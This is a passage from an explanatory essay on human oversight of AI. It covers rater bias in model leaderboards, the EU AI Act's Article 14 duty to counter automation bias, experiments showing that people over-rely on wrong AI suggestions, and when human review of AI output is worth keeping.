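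Blinding fails when raters can recognize a model from its answers, for instance by its tone or favourite formatting. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters who recognize the more famous one choose it 60% of the time. If 30% of raters recognize it, it will win 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50%, or 53%, of the votes. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, a model with a lead of D points should win a share of

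1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Winning 53% of votes therefore corresponds to a lead of about 21 points. If every rater knew the models' names, the lead would be about 70 points. Imperfect blinding removes much of the advantage in this example, but 21 points could still decide the order of two close rivals.

Measuring expectations is more useful when people rate a product they know by name. Suppose people who expected a 6 out of 7 give model A an average rating of 5.4, and people who expected a 5 give model B a 5.2. If each extra point of expectation raises a rating by 0.3, people who expected a 5 would have given A only a 5.1, which is below B's rating.

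Analysts would have to estimate that 0.3 from people who rated the same model but had different expectations of it. If they compared ratings across models, they could mistake the effect of quality for the effect of reputation, since better models often earn better reputations. Even comparing ratings of the same model could mislead them, because people who expect a lot of it may also give it easier tasks.

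Reputation is probably a smaller problem when raters compare two answers from the same model, as they often do in training, because it should help both answers about equally. It can still affect whether a single answer gets a thumbs-up.

Morabito and colleagues claim that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure how expectations are managed at least as much as they measure the models. Their experiment does not establish this, because it measured people's impressions of one named model after three tasks, whereas leaderboard voters choose between two anonymous answers. A direct test would show raters the same pairs of answers with the true model names, swapped names or no names, and count how many votes changed.

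### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include some in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

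These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that awareness of automation bias will be enough. The bias also depends on tiredness, workload, interface design and whether people are accountable for their decisions. Providers control the interface, but deployers (the organizations that use the system) control the workload. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority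 and support, but does not mention automation bias.

The experiments support their doubts. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study all knew the aid could fail, yet most of those who had never seen it fail missed its first failure in the test. Jones and colleagues found that even students who resisted a model's false claims did not become warier of it unless they received feedback.

Wrong AI suggestions also mislead experienced users, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

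Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to put a notice in the manual. They argue that a notice alone would not comply, because the Article requires oversight to be effective. But a court would find it hard to establish that automation bias had occurred. One missed error proves little, so experts would have to look for patterns, such as overseers approving decisions too quickly, which time stamps could show.

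People also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might still reasonably accept the result as fair, since a difference of one person is weak evidence of bias.

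A rule that mentions only overreliance could encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious. Employers would then pay for needless corrections, and wrong ones would harm some people. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers might accept these consequences to keep humans in control of decisions. They would prefer the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on all relevant biases, including people's tendency to reject good advice from algorithms.

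They also point out a gap in the Act. Some systems in the listed areas do not count as high-risk because they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Providers decide for themselves whether this exception applies, yet people can rely too heavily even on a system that is only meant to support them.

### When human review is worth keeping

An imperfect reviewer can still prevent a lot of harm. In the contract example, a reviewer with a correct expectation and a d′ of 1.5 reduces the harm by only 12% if missed errors and false alarms are equally bad, which may not justify reading 1,000 summaries. But if a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the same reviewer more than halves the harm. Review is therefore most worthwhile where errors are serious and a person has some way of detecting them.

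Human review can also protect people in ways that accuracy figures do not measure. Someone denied a loan by an automated system may have an objection that its designers never considered, and a reviewer with the authority to reverse the decision can hear it. Formal authority is not enough if the reviewer never uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the European Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, which held that a decision can count as automated under data-protection law if it rests decisively on a credit score, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise.

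To do more than approve what the system recommends, reviewers need evidence besides its answer, such as the original documents, and enough time to use it. They also need to know the system's error rate on the kinds of cases they review, not just its average, and to learn whether their decisions were right.

An employer could provide some of that feedback by mixing known errors into the work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. This would give reviewers practice with failures and keep errors from becoming so rare that they stopped expecting any. The employer would also learn how well the review works. If a reviewer caught only 5 of 20 planted errors, many real ones would probably be getting through.

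If an employer plants errors in AI output for reviewers to catch, Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that those errors should resemble every important kind of real error, including omissions. The employer would also have to count the correct answers that reviewers reject.
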